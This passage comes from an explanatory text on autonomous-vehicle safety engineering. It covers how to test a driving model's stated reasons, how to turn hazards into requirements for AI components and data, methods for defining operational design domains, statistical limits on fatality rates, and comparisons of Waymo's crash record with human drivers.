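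The model would plan 20 paths for each version of the recording, from the same random starts. The testers would measure speed and distance to the cyclist directly, so no language model would have to judge the result. A change would count only if it was larger than 95 per cent of the changes caused by editing empty road. Where removing the cyclist had no effect, they would also remove the other likely causes, alone and together with her, in case either of two causes was enough to produce the same behaviour. In about 50 scenes, they would repeat the removal on a track with a dummy cyclist and a real van, to check that an edited recording has the same effect as an empty street.

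The first two rows show whether the text gives the real cause. If the predictions hold in 900 of the 1,000 random scenes, the true rate is probably between 88 and 92 per cent. The last row shows whether the text helps to steer the car, which is a separate question because a text can give the correct cause without helping to steer.

A high score would still not be enough, because in most traffic cars slow down for whatever is directly in front of them. A simple program that always named the nearest object in the car's path would often be right without any access to the network. The text should therefore be tested on scenes where it and the program name different objects. If removing the objects confirms the text in 100 of 120 such scenes, an engineer can learn something from the text that she could not have guessed from the video, but not if the test confirms the program just as often.

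## Specifying in advance where and how an AI component is used

Engineers can test a model's stated reasons only once the model is finished. They have to specify much earlier what each AI component is for and in which conditions it must work, because they design the rest of the car around those decisions.

Specifying the function of a cyclist detector starts with its inputs and outputs. The detector might receive ten images a second from the front cameras and output a position, a speed and a confidence value for each cyclist. The specification also has to name the parts of the car that use these outputs, because they tolerate different errors. A planner can tolerate an occasional false detection, which only slows the car a little, but it can't tolerate a missed cyclist. An emergency brake that reacts to false detections endangers the traffic behind.

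Engineers can easily overlook some of these uses. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes perception software that finds vehicles and pedestrians and also judges whether the car is inside its operational design domain. The paper's example, from the chip maker Qualcomm, is a driver-assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. If the software wrongly judges a road suitable, drivers may let go of the wheel where they still need to steer.

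A safety requirement is different from a description of what a component should do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a car whose function is to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if this would force anyone driving at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could get into the correct lane before every turn and still violate this requirement each time.

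### From a hazard to a requirement on the data

Safety requirements for an AI component start with what could go wrong with the whole vehicle. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers malfunctions such as a dead camera or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could prevent the harm. In the rating table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, a driverless car that fails to react to a cyclist would probably get the highest rating on all three scales, which leads to ASIL D. If an attentive driver could normally step in, it would get ASIL C. Hazards with low ratings are labelled QM, for quality management, and need no special safety measures under this standard.

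ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. For example, a detector may miss a cyclist at dusk while working exactly as designed. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that engineers often wrongly assume that a QM label rules out such hazards. They gave the unwanted activation of hands-off driving a QM label because the driver remains responsible, but they still had to assess the remaining risk under ISO 21448. They assumed this risk was too high and therefore required the car to use diverse sensing to confirm that it is inside its domain. The example shows how the procedure works but includes no measurement of the risk.

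ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards and explains how to turn the resulting requirements into requirements on an AI system and its data. AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component, takes a similar approach. Its requirements cover performance, such as how many cyclists the detector may miss, and robustness, meaning the changes in conditions under which the detector must maintain that performance. The steps for the cyclist detector could look like this, with invented figures.

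| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | At most 1 dangerous pass in 1,000,000 encounters with cyclists |
| Planner and detector together | At most 1 in 10,000, because an independent check stops 99 out of 100 bad paths |
| Detector | Report each cyclist near the car's path before she is 25 metres away, and miss at most 1 in 20,000 |
| Model | Place her within 20 centimetres of her true sideways position, and keep to the same limit on misses at dusk, in rain and when a van hides half of her |
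| Data | Training images of all these conditions, and 60,000 separate test encounters for each |

The 25 metres consist of the 21 metres the car needs to stop from 40 km/h for a fallen cyclist, plus a 4-metre margin. With 60,000 test encounters and no misses, the engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the detector meets its limit.

The requirement is set per encounter rather than per image because misses tend to repeat from one image to the next. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a cyclist in one image out of ten would miss the cyclist in five consecutive images only once in 100,000 sequences. Because they tend to repeat, a detector can score well on single images and still score poorly on encounters.

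An average can also hide poor detection of one group of people. If 1 cyclist in 400 rides a cargo bike and the detector misses 1 cargo bike in 100, these misses account for only half of the permitted total. Wiesbrock (2026) makes this point about people on railway tracks in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. A system that misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin can still meet a limit on the average, so he wants the limit to apply to each group separately.

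An AI component can also impose requirements on the vehicle. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates how full a battery is, describes repeated feedback between the AI system and the vehicle's safety concept. If the detector is reliable only up to 18 metres, the carmaker can collect more data or restrict the conditions of use by limiting the car to 30 km/h, at which it stops within 13 metres.

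No figure in the table comes from a standard. ISO acknowledges that AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements, so ISO/PAS 8800 provides principles that each project must use to make its own argument. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises the more serious objection that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, when nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. In the table, this breakdown is the step from the first row to the third, and it depends on the claim that the independent check stops 99 out of 100 bad paths.

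### Models without a separate detector

An end-to-end model has no detector to which the requirement could apply, so the step to the third row is impossible. The network receives images and outputs a path. It may represent the cyclist somewhere in its intermediate numbers from 30 metres away, or only from 15, and the path doesn't show which. ISO/PAS 8800 still applies, since ISO doesn't restrict it to particular AI methods, but the AI component is now nearly the whole driving system.

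Some end-to-end networks still have a stage to which the requirement can apply. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes networks such as UniAD, which have separate stages for perception and planning, from networks that plan without any explicit perception task and from vision-language models. In a network like UniAD, engineers could require the perception stage to report the cyclist at 25 metres. Meeting that requirement would prove that the information was available in the network, but not that the planned path depended on it. The same limitation applies to Waymo's design, with its object list and embeddings.

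Engineers can also attach the requirement to the planned path. In all but 1 of 10,000 encounters, the model would have to plan either to stay behind the cyclist or to pass her with at least 1.5 metres to spare. Khlaaf's limit on how hard other drivers have to brake has the same form, because it refers only to the car's effect on others. Such a requirement covers what matters on the road and applies to any model design. Testing it takes closed-loop simulation instead of labelled images. At 20 seconds each, 30,000 encounters amount to 167 hours of simulated driving, which is not much, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated cyclists are. If the model fails, the requirement doesn't help engineers find out why.

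A third substitute is a requirement on the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues trace safety requirements to measurable properties of a data set, such as a minimum number of distinct objects, labels for how much of each object is hidden, and set amounts of driving by country, weather, light and type of road. This works for any network, and an auditor can check, for example, whether the data contain 5,000 cyclists beside opening doors. But meeting the requirement only guarantees that the network had the chance to learn from such examples.

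Only the requirement on the path directly limits dangerous passes, so the safety case should rely mainly on it. When the model fails this requirement, the other two help show which data are missing.

### Describing the conditions of use

A requirement such as "at most 1 bad path in 10,000 encounters" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which encounters count. The operational design domain (ODD) does this by setting out the conditions the requirement covers, and regulators also use it to decide where a car may drive itself. The British specification PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) provide a common vocabulary for these conditions. Both sort them into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery includes the type of road, its lanes, its junctions and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather,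 light and particles such as smoke or dust. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the car's own speed.

For a car on the street with the vans, the domain might allow urban roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h, daylight and dusk, rain up to a stated intensity, and traffic that includes cyclists. A shared vocabulary prevents misunderstandings between companies, for instance about how much rain per hour counts as heavy, and lets a regulator compare two cars.

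A specification needs to describe how conditions affect each other as well as list their permitted ranges. A car might handle 50 km/h or heavy rain, but not both together. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates the taxonomy, which contains the attributes and their ranges, from what it calls the ontology, which describes how the attributes depend on one another. Experts can often name the ranges but find the dependencies much harder to write down beforehand.

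Whoever specifies a domain also has to decide how to treat conditions they haven't listed. In practice, an unlisted feature is allowed in all its variations. If unlisted conditions were excluded, the car could never drive, since no list covers the colour of every van or the reflections in its windows.

### Ten attributes and 9.8 million combinations

A domain with only ten attributes of five values each, such as five levels of rain and five levels of light, has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. The earlier test with eight factors took about three months of simulated driving, but the same test with ten would take more than six years. Real domains have many more attributes, and each combination would need many repetitions to measure a failure rate.

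Software testers usually respond by covering every pair of values. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. A single test covers 45 of them, and about 40 well-chosen tests can cover them all. This greatly reduces the number of tests needed if most faults require no more than two conditions. The failure with the cyclist may require three: dusk, parked vans beside her and an opening door. There are 15,000 such combinations of three values, and 40 tests can include at most 4,800 of them, less than a third.

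The alternative is a random sample of real driving. It can include combinations of any number of conditions, as well as features that nobody listed, but a sample of 100,000 encounters has a 37 per cent chance of missing a combination that occurs on average once in 100,000.

Covering pairs and sampling also serve different purposes. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86 per cent on one of 900 dogs and 100 cats, and 90.7 per cent with the real proportions in Germany. A test set that covers pairs contains each value about equally often, so it can reveal that a detector fails at dusk, but the detector's average score on it is a poor guide to performance on real roads.

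### Three sets of conditions

The main difficulty with specifying conditions is that it is easy to confuse the conditions in the declared domain, those in the training data, and those in which the model performs well. These three sets overlap, but the traffic signs that Hodge and colleagues use as examples, together with three invented ones, show how much the sets can differ.

| Sign | In the declared domain | In the training data | Model reads it well |
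|---|---|---|---|
| Common European stop sign (invented) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European sign that the model failed to learn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rare European sign | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Rare European sign that resembles a common one (invented) | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Chinese sign | No | No | No |
| American stop sign in bought-in images (invented) | No | Yes | Yes |

The danger comes from signs in the declared domain that the model recognizes poorly, because the car is allowed to drive there and a monitor that only checks whether it has left the domain raises no alarm. Hodge and colleagues draw the model's region as an approximation of the domain with holes in it. They attribute the missing areas around the region to poor data and the holes to poor learning. More images may therefore help with a rare sign, but not necessarily with one the model failed to learn from the images it already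 had.

A company can redefine the declared domain at will and change the training data by collecting more, but it has to test the model to find out where it performs well. Recent research has tried different ways to make these sets agree. Christensen and colleagues derive the domain from recorded data, Braat and colleagues use the contents of the training data to predict performance, and Wiesbrock describes the domain so that test results are meaningful for it.

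### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, replace the experts' list with a calculation. Each recorded condition xᵢ becomes an anchor point with an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinities combine into one value for any new condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

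If a new combination of speed, rain and light has affinities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to three recorded ones, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.82. The combination belongs to the domain if this value reaches a threshold. The team sets the threshold on separate data, as with the error margin in conformal prediction, so that it wrongly excludes only a chosen share of normal conditions. Engineers can also enter conditions that must stay outside the domain, and the procedure then shrinks the influence of nearby anchor points.

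The team tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true domains were known. They used 622,110 recorded states for the system that advises pilots to climb or descend and 385,925 for the one that advises turns. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the domain, compared with 79 and 74 per cent if it had accepted every condition. The method was also very cautious, recognising only 59 and 46 per cent of the conditions inside the domain at the calibrated threshold, because the recordings did not cover large parts of it.

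A further test used a domain with a region cut out of it. The simplest boundary, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data, wrongly included 54.7 per cent of the test points from the missing region. The new method included 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent when it was given examples of what to exclude.

The results are good when there are many recordings and few attributes. In a test on sparse artificial data with five dimensions, the derived domain overlapped the true one by at most 3 per cent at a fixed threshold with the default reach of the anchor points, but by up to 59 per cent with another setting. Describing a city street with ten attributes would make the data even sparser.

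The larger problem, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If human drivers often squeeze past cyclists in the recordings, those conditions fall well inside the domain. The method does bring the declared domain into line with the recorded data, which is useful because it prevents a company from claiming to cover conditions it has never recorded. But it does not locate a sign that appeared in the training data and that the model failed to learn.

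### Predicting competence from the training data

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tried to predict directly how well a planner would perform. The team, mostly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, converted scenes from the nuPlan data set into knowledge graphs, which store a scene as objects and the relations between them, such as "vehicle on lane" or "lane leads to crossing". They then searched each graph for nine patterns, among them driving on a straight road, approaching an intersection, entering a roundabout and having a vehicle ahead. The score for a scene s is

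competence(s) = coverage(s) × (1 − complexity(s))

Coverage is the number of training scenes with the same set of patterns, divided by a number the team considers sufficient, and it can't exceed 1. Complexity rises with the variety of objects, the number of obstacles and the presence of other road users close to a fast-moving car. If the team considers 2,000 scenes sufficient and the training data contain 500 with the same patterns, coverage is 0.25. With a complexity of 0.2, competence is 0.2.

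The team trained a planner on data from Singapore, where they had 179,144 scenes, and tested it on data from Boston. Higher competence scores went with smaller errors, as they had hoped, but the correlations were only between −0.09 and −0.10, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the planner's errors. The link is statistically significant, so it is probably real, but it is much too weak for deciding when a car should slow down. The share of scenes in which the planned path ended more than two metres off even rose between the lowest scores and the middle ones.

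Braat and colleagues offer two explanations. A model may handle an unfamiliar scene correctly, for example by waiting behind a stationary vehicle. The graphs or the nine patterns may also leave out context that affects the model's performance. The choice of cities suggests one example, since traffic drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, and none of the nine patterns includes this difference. The planner therefore had an unfamiliar task even in scenes with a perfect coverage score.

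The same weakness appears on the street with the vans. None of the patterns includes a cyclist, a parked van or a door, so the scene would probably count as an ordinary straight road with thousands of examples. The nearby cyclist would raise the complexity score a little. More patterns would help, as the team suggests, but each one would also split the training data into smaller groups, until few scenes had enough matching examples.

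The method is more convincing as a description of a data set. In the Singapore data, the car was entering, leaving or driving on a roundabout in only 508 cases. A company can see from this number that it has little basis for including roundabouts in its declared domain.

### Adding probabilities to the domain

Wiesbrock keeps the experts' list of attributes and adds how often each combination occurs. If P(k) is the probability of combination k in the domain and q(k) is the model's failure rate in it, the failure rate for the whole domain is

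q = Σ P(k) · q(k)

This lets engineers use unrepresentative test results. They can test dusk and opening doors far more often than these occur, measure q(k) precisely in those conditions, and then weight the results by P(k).

Nobody could write down 9.8 million probabilities by hand. Wiesbrock's method needs only the probabilities for each attribute by itself and a simple description of the dependencies, for instance that fewer people cycle in the rain. An algorithm computes the rest. Ignoring the dependencies can distort a test. Suppose it rains 10 per cent of the time and the car meets a cyclist in 5 per cent of scenes. If rain and cyclists were independent, they would occur together in 0.5 per cent of scenes. If cyclists are half as common in rain as in dry weather, the figure is about 0.26 per cent, so a test that assumed independence would give scenes with cyclists in the rain almost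 twice the weight they should have.

The resulting model of the domain can serve as a requirements document, because a customer and a developer can agree on it before anyone trains a network. It also determines how many tests are enough. Wiesbrock's formula gives about 31,500 tests to show that a system misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, if the true rate is half that and the risk of each kind of wrong conclusion is 5 per cent. For a limit of 1 in a million, it gives about 31.5 million.

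The method's theory is more developed than the evidence for it. Its worked example is about trains, whose tracks limit what can happen far more than a street does. The example shows how to build the model but does not test a real detector against it. Wiesbrock refers to earlier experiments in which even rough probabilities worked better than a purely combinatorial selection of tests.

The paper's most useful idea may be its rule for when to stop adding detail. Engineers should keep dividing the conditions until all scenes in the same class are likely to have the same failure rate. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone can do this systematically, but engineers can at least use the rule to test whether a given list of attributes is good enough.

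### Features that nobody listed

All three methods begin with attributes that people chose, but a network may fail on something nobody listed, such as a reflection in a window. A domain defined by rain, light and road type would then be a poor guide to failure, however precisely an engineer measured each attribute. The same problem weakens the safety case for a learned planner.

Narrowing the domain after each finding, as is usually proposed, works only if the car can recognise the condition in time and avoid it while remaining useful. If the model fails with low sun, the company can exclude roads that face the sun in the last hour before sunset. The car can calculate the sun's position from the clock and the map, and it remains useful without those roads at that hour. Reflections in van windows can't be excluded this way, because the car is already on the street when its cameras detect one,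 and excluding every street where one might appear would leave the car nowhere to drive.

The strength of the reply also depends on how many separate causes there are. Suppose a model makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 km and a fleet drives 100 million km, producing 10,000 mistakes to study. If 1,000 causes contribute equally, each appears about ten times, and engineers can find almost all of them. If a million causes contribute equally, only about 1 per cent of them appear, nearly always just once, and excluding those hardly lowers the failure rate. Nobody has published figures that show which case is closer to the truth for a current driving model. In both cases, someone on the road has to encounter each cause before the company can exclude it, and retraining the model may introduce new causes.

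Declared domains are still useful despite this objection. Darkness, heavy rain and high speed make driving harder with any cameras and brakes, so excluding them reduces risk whatever the network has learned. But the objection does mean that a company can't assume its model performs equally well everywhere inside the domain.

### Testing whether a domain predicts failure

A company could check this for a particular model. Before the test, it would write down the classes of conditions in the model's domain and the failure rate it expects in each. Independent testers would then collect new encounters from streets and months the developers hadn't used, and count the failures in each class. Good predictions should match these counts to within chance variation, and should match them better than a simple rule does, such as one that predicts failures from speed alone.

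A wrong list of attributes can still produce matching totals, so a match is not enough. Suppose the company predicts 1 failure per 1,000 encounters for cyclists beside parked vans at dusk, and the testers find exactly 40 failures in 40,000 encounters. They then split the class by a feature that isn't in the domain.

| Encounters at dusk | Number | Failures expected | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
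| With a reflection in a van's window | 4,000 | 4 | 30 |
| Without one | 36,000 | 36 | 10 |

The predicted failure rate was right on average, but the attributes in the domain did not explain the failures. The prediction would be far too low on a street with more reflecting windows. To find such features without mistaking chance patterns for real ones, the testers could let a program group similar images in one half of the data, pick the feature that best separates failures from successes, and check it only on the other half. If no feature they try makes a difference there, the classes are probably fine-grained enough for practical use.

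They would also test the boundary by running the model, in simulation or on a closed track, in slightly heavier rain or at slightly higher speed than the domain allows. If it fails no more often there than just inside the boundary, the boundary doesn't mark where the model becomes unreliable, though there may be other good reasons for it, such as the limits of a sensor. If failures rise steeply well before the boundary, the declared domain is too large, and the company should move the limit inwards before it makes more cars.

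## What performance figures can and cannot say about failure

A company has to count failures to find out whether a model fails more often at the edge of its declared domain than inside it, and the result depends on what it counts. Engineers can score a cyclist detector on labelled images, score the whole model in simulated drives, or divide the fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven. A model can improve by one of these measures and get worse by another.

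### From detector scores to driving scores

A detector's precision (the share of its detections that are right) and recall (the share of real objects it finds) depend on the confidence threshold above which it reports an object. If engineers lower the threshold, the detector finds more cyclists but also mistakes more bushes for cyclists.

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right in 90 per cent of the cases where it reports 90 per cent confidence. To measure this, engineers sort the detections into groups by confidence and calculate

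calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · | share correct in group b − average confidence in group b |

where n_b is the number of detections in group b and N is the total. Planners rely on calibration when they weigh a 15 per cent chance that a cyclist moves left against the cost of waiting. But a detector can be calibrated on average and badly wrong in one condition. If it is right in 95 per cent of its "90 per cent" cases by day and in 45 per cent at dusk, and a tenth of the cases occur at dusk, the overall share is exactly 90 per cent.

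A better detector can also make the car drive worse. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 objects, 100 of them cyclists close to the car's path. The old detector misses 500 objects, including one of these cyclists. The new one misses only 300, but they include four of the cyclists. Recall has risen from 95 to 97 per cent, mostly because the new detector finds more distant parked cars, but the dangerous misses have quadrupled. Engineers may also have tuned the planner to the old detector's errors. If that detector always placed cyclists 20 centimetres too close to the car, the car will pass 20 centimetres closer to them once a more accurate detector is installed.

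Closed-loop scores include such effects, but they have a similar weakness. Some benchmarks give a drive zero if the car causes a collision, and otherwise a score of up to 1 based on factors such as progress and comfort. A planner that scores 0.95 in 99 drives and causes a collision in the hundredth averages 0.94. It ranks above a slower planner that scores 0.93 in all 100 drives and never crashes. Open-loop and closed-loop results can also diverge. Alpamayo 2 Super's path error was almost the same as its predecessor's, but its score in closed-loop simulation was nearly a tenth higher.

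Crash rates measure what matters most to the public, but they depend heavily on other drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars and judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of them. If better driving had prevented half of the other ten, the crash rate would have fallen by only 8 per cent. Crash rates also leave out near misses, such as a car passing a cyclist with 40 centimetres to spare.

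### Miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that a fleet may have none to count. A record without deaths still sets a limit on how high the true rate can plausibly be. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently of one another at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for a small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

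e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

If no events occur in n miles, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n per mile, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation made the best-known use of this argument in 2016. They used figures from a year in which the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show a lower rate, a fleet must therefore drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles, without a death.

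The number of clean miles required depends on the human fatality rate used for comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the requirement to 224 million miles. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in four American urban areas, excluding motorways. That is 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 136 million. This rate is a better comparison for a city fleet, but it is still imperfect because many of those human miles were on faster roads than the ones where Waymo mostly drives.

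Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its regularly updated web page *Safety Impact*. That is close to the well-known figure of 275 million, but the rule of three applies only when there have been no fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo did not cause that crash, but it counts in this comparison because the human rate also includes blameless drivers. The upper bound on the fatal crash rate over n miles rises to 4.74/n with one crash and 6.3/n with two. Over 271.3 million miles, one fatal crash would put the bound at 1.7 per 100 million, below the urban human rate of 2.2, and two would put it at 2.3, just above. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately and explains that it has driven too few miles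 for a statistically significant result.

### When the model changes

These calculations assume that the same driver drove every mile. A retrained network is in a sense a new driver, so strictly its mileage count restarts at zero. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 170.7 million driverless miles at the end of 2025, so the company has since driven roughly 15 to 17 million a month. If it replaced its model every two months, each version would drive about 32 million miles. Driving that far without a fatal crash would only show that the fatal crash rate is below 9.4 per 100 million miles.

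Waymo pools the miles driven by all versions of its system. It argues that dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse, that recent versions account for most of the miles anyway, and that researchers have long pooled several manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the company's cars have made the roads safer so far, but the pooled rate is weaker evidence about the version on the road today. Suppose the latest version accounts for 5 per cent of the miles and has five times as many injury crashes per mile as the others. The pooled rate rises by only 20 per cent, and a reduction of 82 per cent compared with human drivers becomes one of 78 per cent, which would still look excellent.

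Insurers face a similar problem when a fleet moves to conditions with little history. Credibility weighting, named in the pricing paper's title, blends a short new record with a longer old one. Suppose earlier versions had 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and the new version has had three in its first two million miles, a rate of 1.5 per million. If an actuary gives the new record a weight of 0.2, the estimate is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.86 crashes per million miles. The right weight depends on how much versions usually differ. For a learned model, engineers have to estimate that from tests because they can't determine it from the changes in the model's parameters.

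### Waymo's crash record

For less severe outcomes there are enough crashes to compare. The British consultation relies on *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The paper is the latest of these comparisons to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and the Department for Transport cites its finding of 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo has since applied the same method to almost five times as many miles. The counts in the first three rows follow from the reductions Waymo publishes.

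| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Human drivers over the same miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

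The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on Waymo's crash counts that treats the human benchmark as exact. They therefore reflect chance variation in those counts but not uncertainty in the benchmark.

To build that benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police crash reports and official mileage from the counties where the cars operate, and kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. An estimated 32 per cent of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, so they divided the human injury rate by 0.68. They did not make this correction to the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

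A fleet's crash rate is comparable to the human rate of crashed vehicles, not the rate of crashes, because the fleet's record counts each of its vehicles in a crash. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would look 1.8 times as dangerous if its rate were compared with the crash rate.

To match police records, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a Waymo passes a cyclist too closely and she swerves into a parked van, this comparison does not count her injury.

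### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Their study is a preprint submitted to a journal. They used reports that companies must file with the federal regulator NHTSA after crashes involving automated vehicles. They started with 1,692 records for mid-2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents under manual control and trivial events such as a scraped undercarriage. This left 736 crashes.

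Companies have had to report far smaller bumps than human drivers do. Three researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. At least two had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They counted 159 crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

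The results by crash type show more about how the cars behave. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often, and chance could explain the second difference. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate. This ratio rests on three crashes, and its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the data are compatible with a rate far below that of human drivers or more than three times as high. Waymo's own later figure is much better, but it covers only crashes with injuries, over five times the distance.

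The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco, where IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap arises because the first figure includes crashes without injuries. Injury crashes in the IIHS data were 76 per cent fewer. The larger part comes from the human drivers used for comparison. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 is probably geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice seems fairer for this purpose, but the example shows that the choice of human drivers can matter far more than the statistical interval.

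### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the IIHS result as beating a standard that is much too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that beating it doesn't make a fleet safe. Waymo answers that the comparison measures the effect on today's traffic, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The company points to a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that it carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all drivers and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of the newest cars. The second comparison accounts for better cars, but only indirectly for better drivers. Still, the margin is large. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver,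 Waymo's rate would be 64 per cent below theirs.

A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure, which lowers its injury rate. IIHS found no occupants in 31 of the 64 Waymo cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect using crashes from all driverless operators. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the more serious crashes overall, and in 44 per cent of those where the automated car had people in it. The figure for human drivers was 66 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, its reduction would shrink from 82 to about 72 per cent. This is a rough guide, since trips with passengers may differ in route and time of day. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to everyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the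 car. The reply is convincing, because airbag crashes also fell by 82 per cent.

The correction for unreported crashes matters about as much. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent. The correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities.

Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark accounts for road type, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it limits what we can conclude from it. For example, none of the cities has much snow, so the figures contain almost no information about driving in snow.

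Finally, Waymo supplies both the mileage and the crash descriptions. It publishes a list of its crashes and its miles by area, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, but the descriptions are harder to check. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify crashes from the operators' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes the misses to the operators' wording. When he used the points of contact instead, automated cars were still the striking vehicle far less often than human drivers. In rear-end crashes, they struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck, compared with 1 for human drivers. The IIHS finding about rear-end crashes therefore doesn't depend on operators describing the crashes favourably.

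### Other developers

No other company offers comparable evidence. American law requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) states that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including those with a person supervising, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. A 2024 study by Chen and Shladover compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023.

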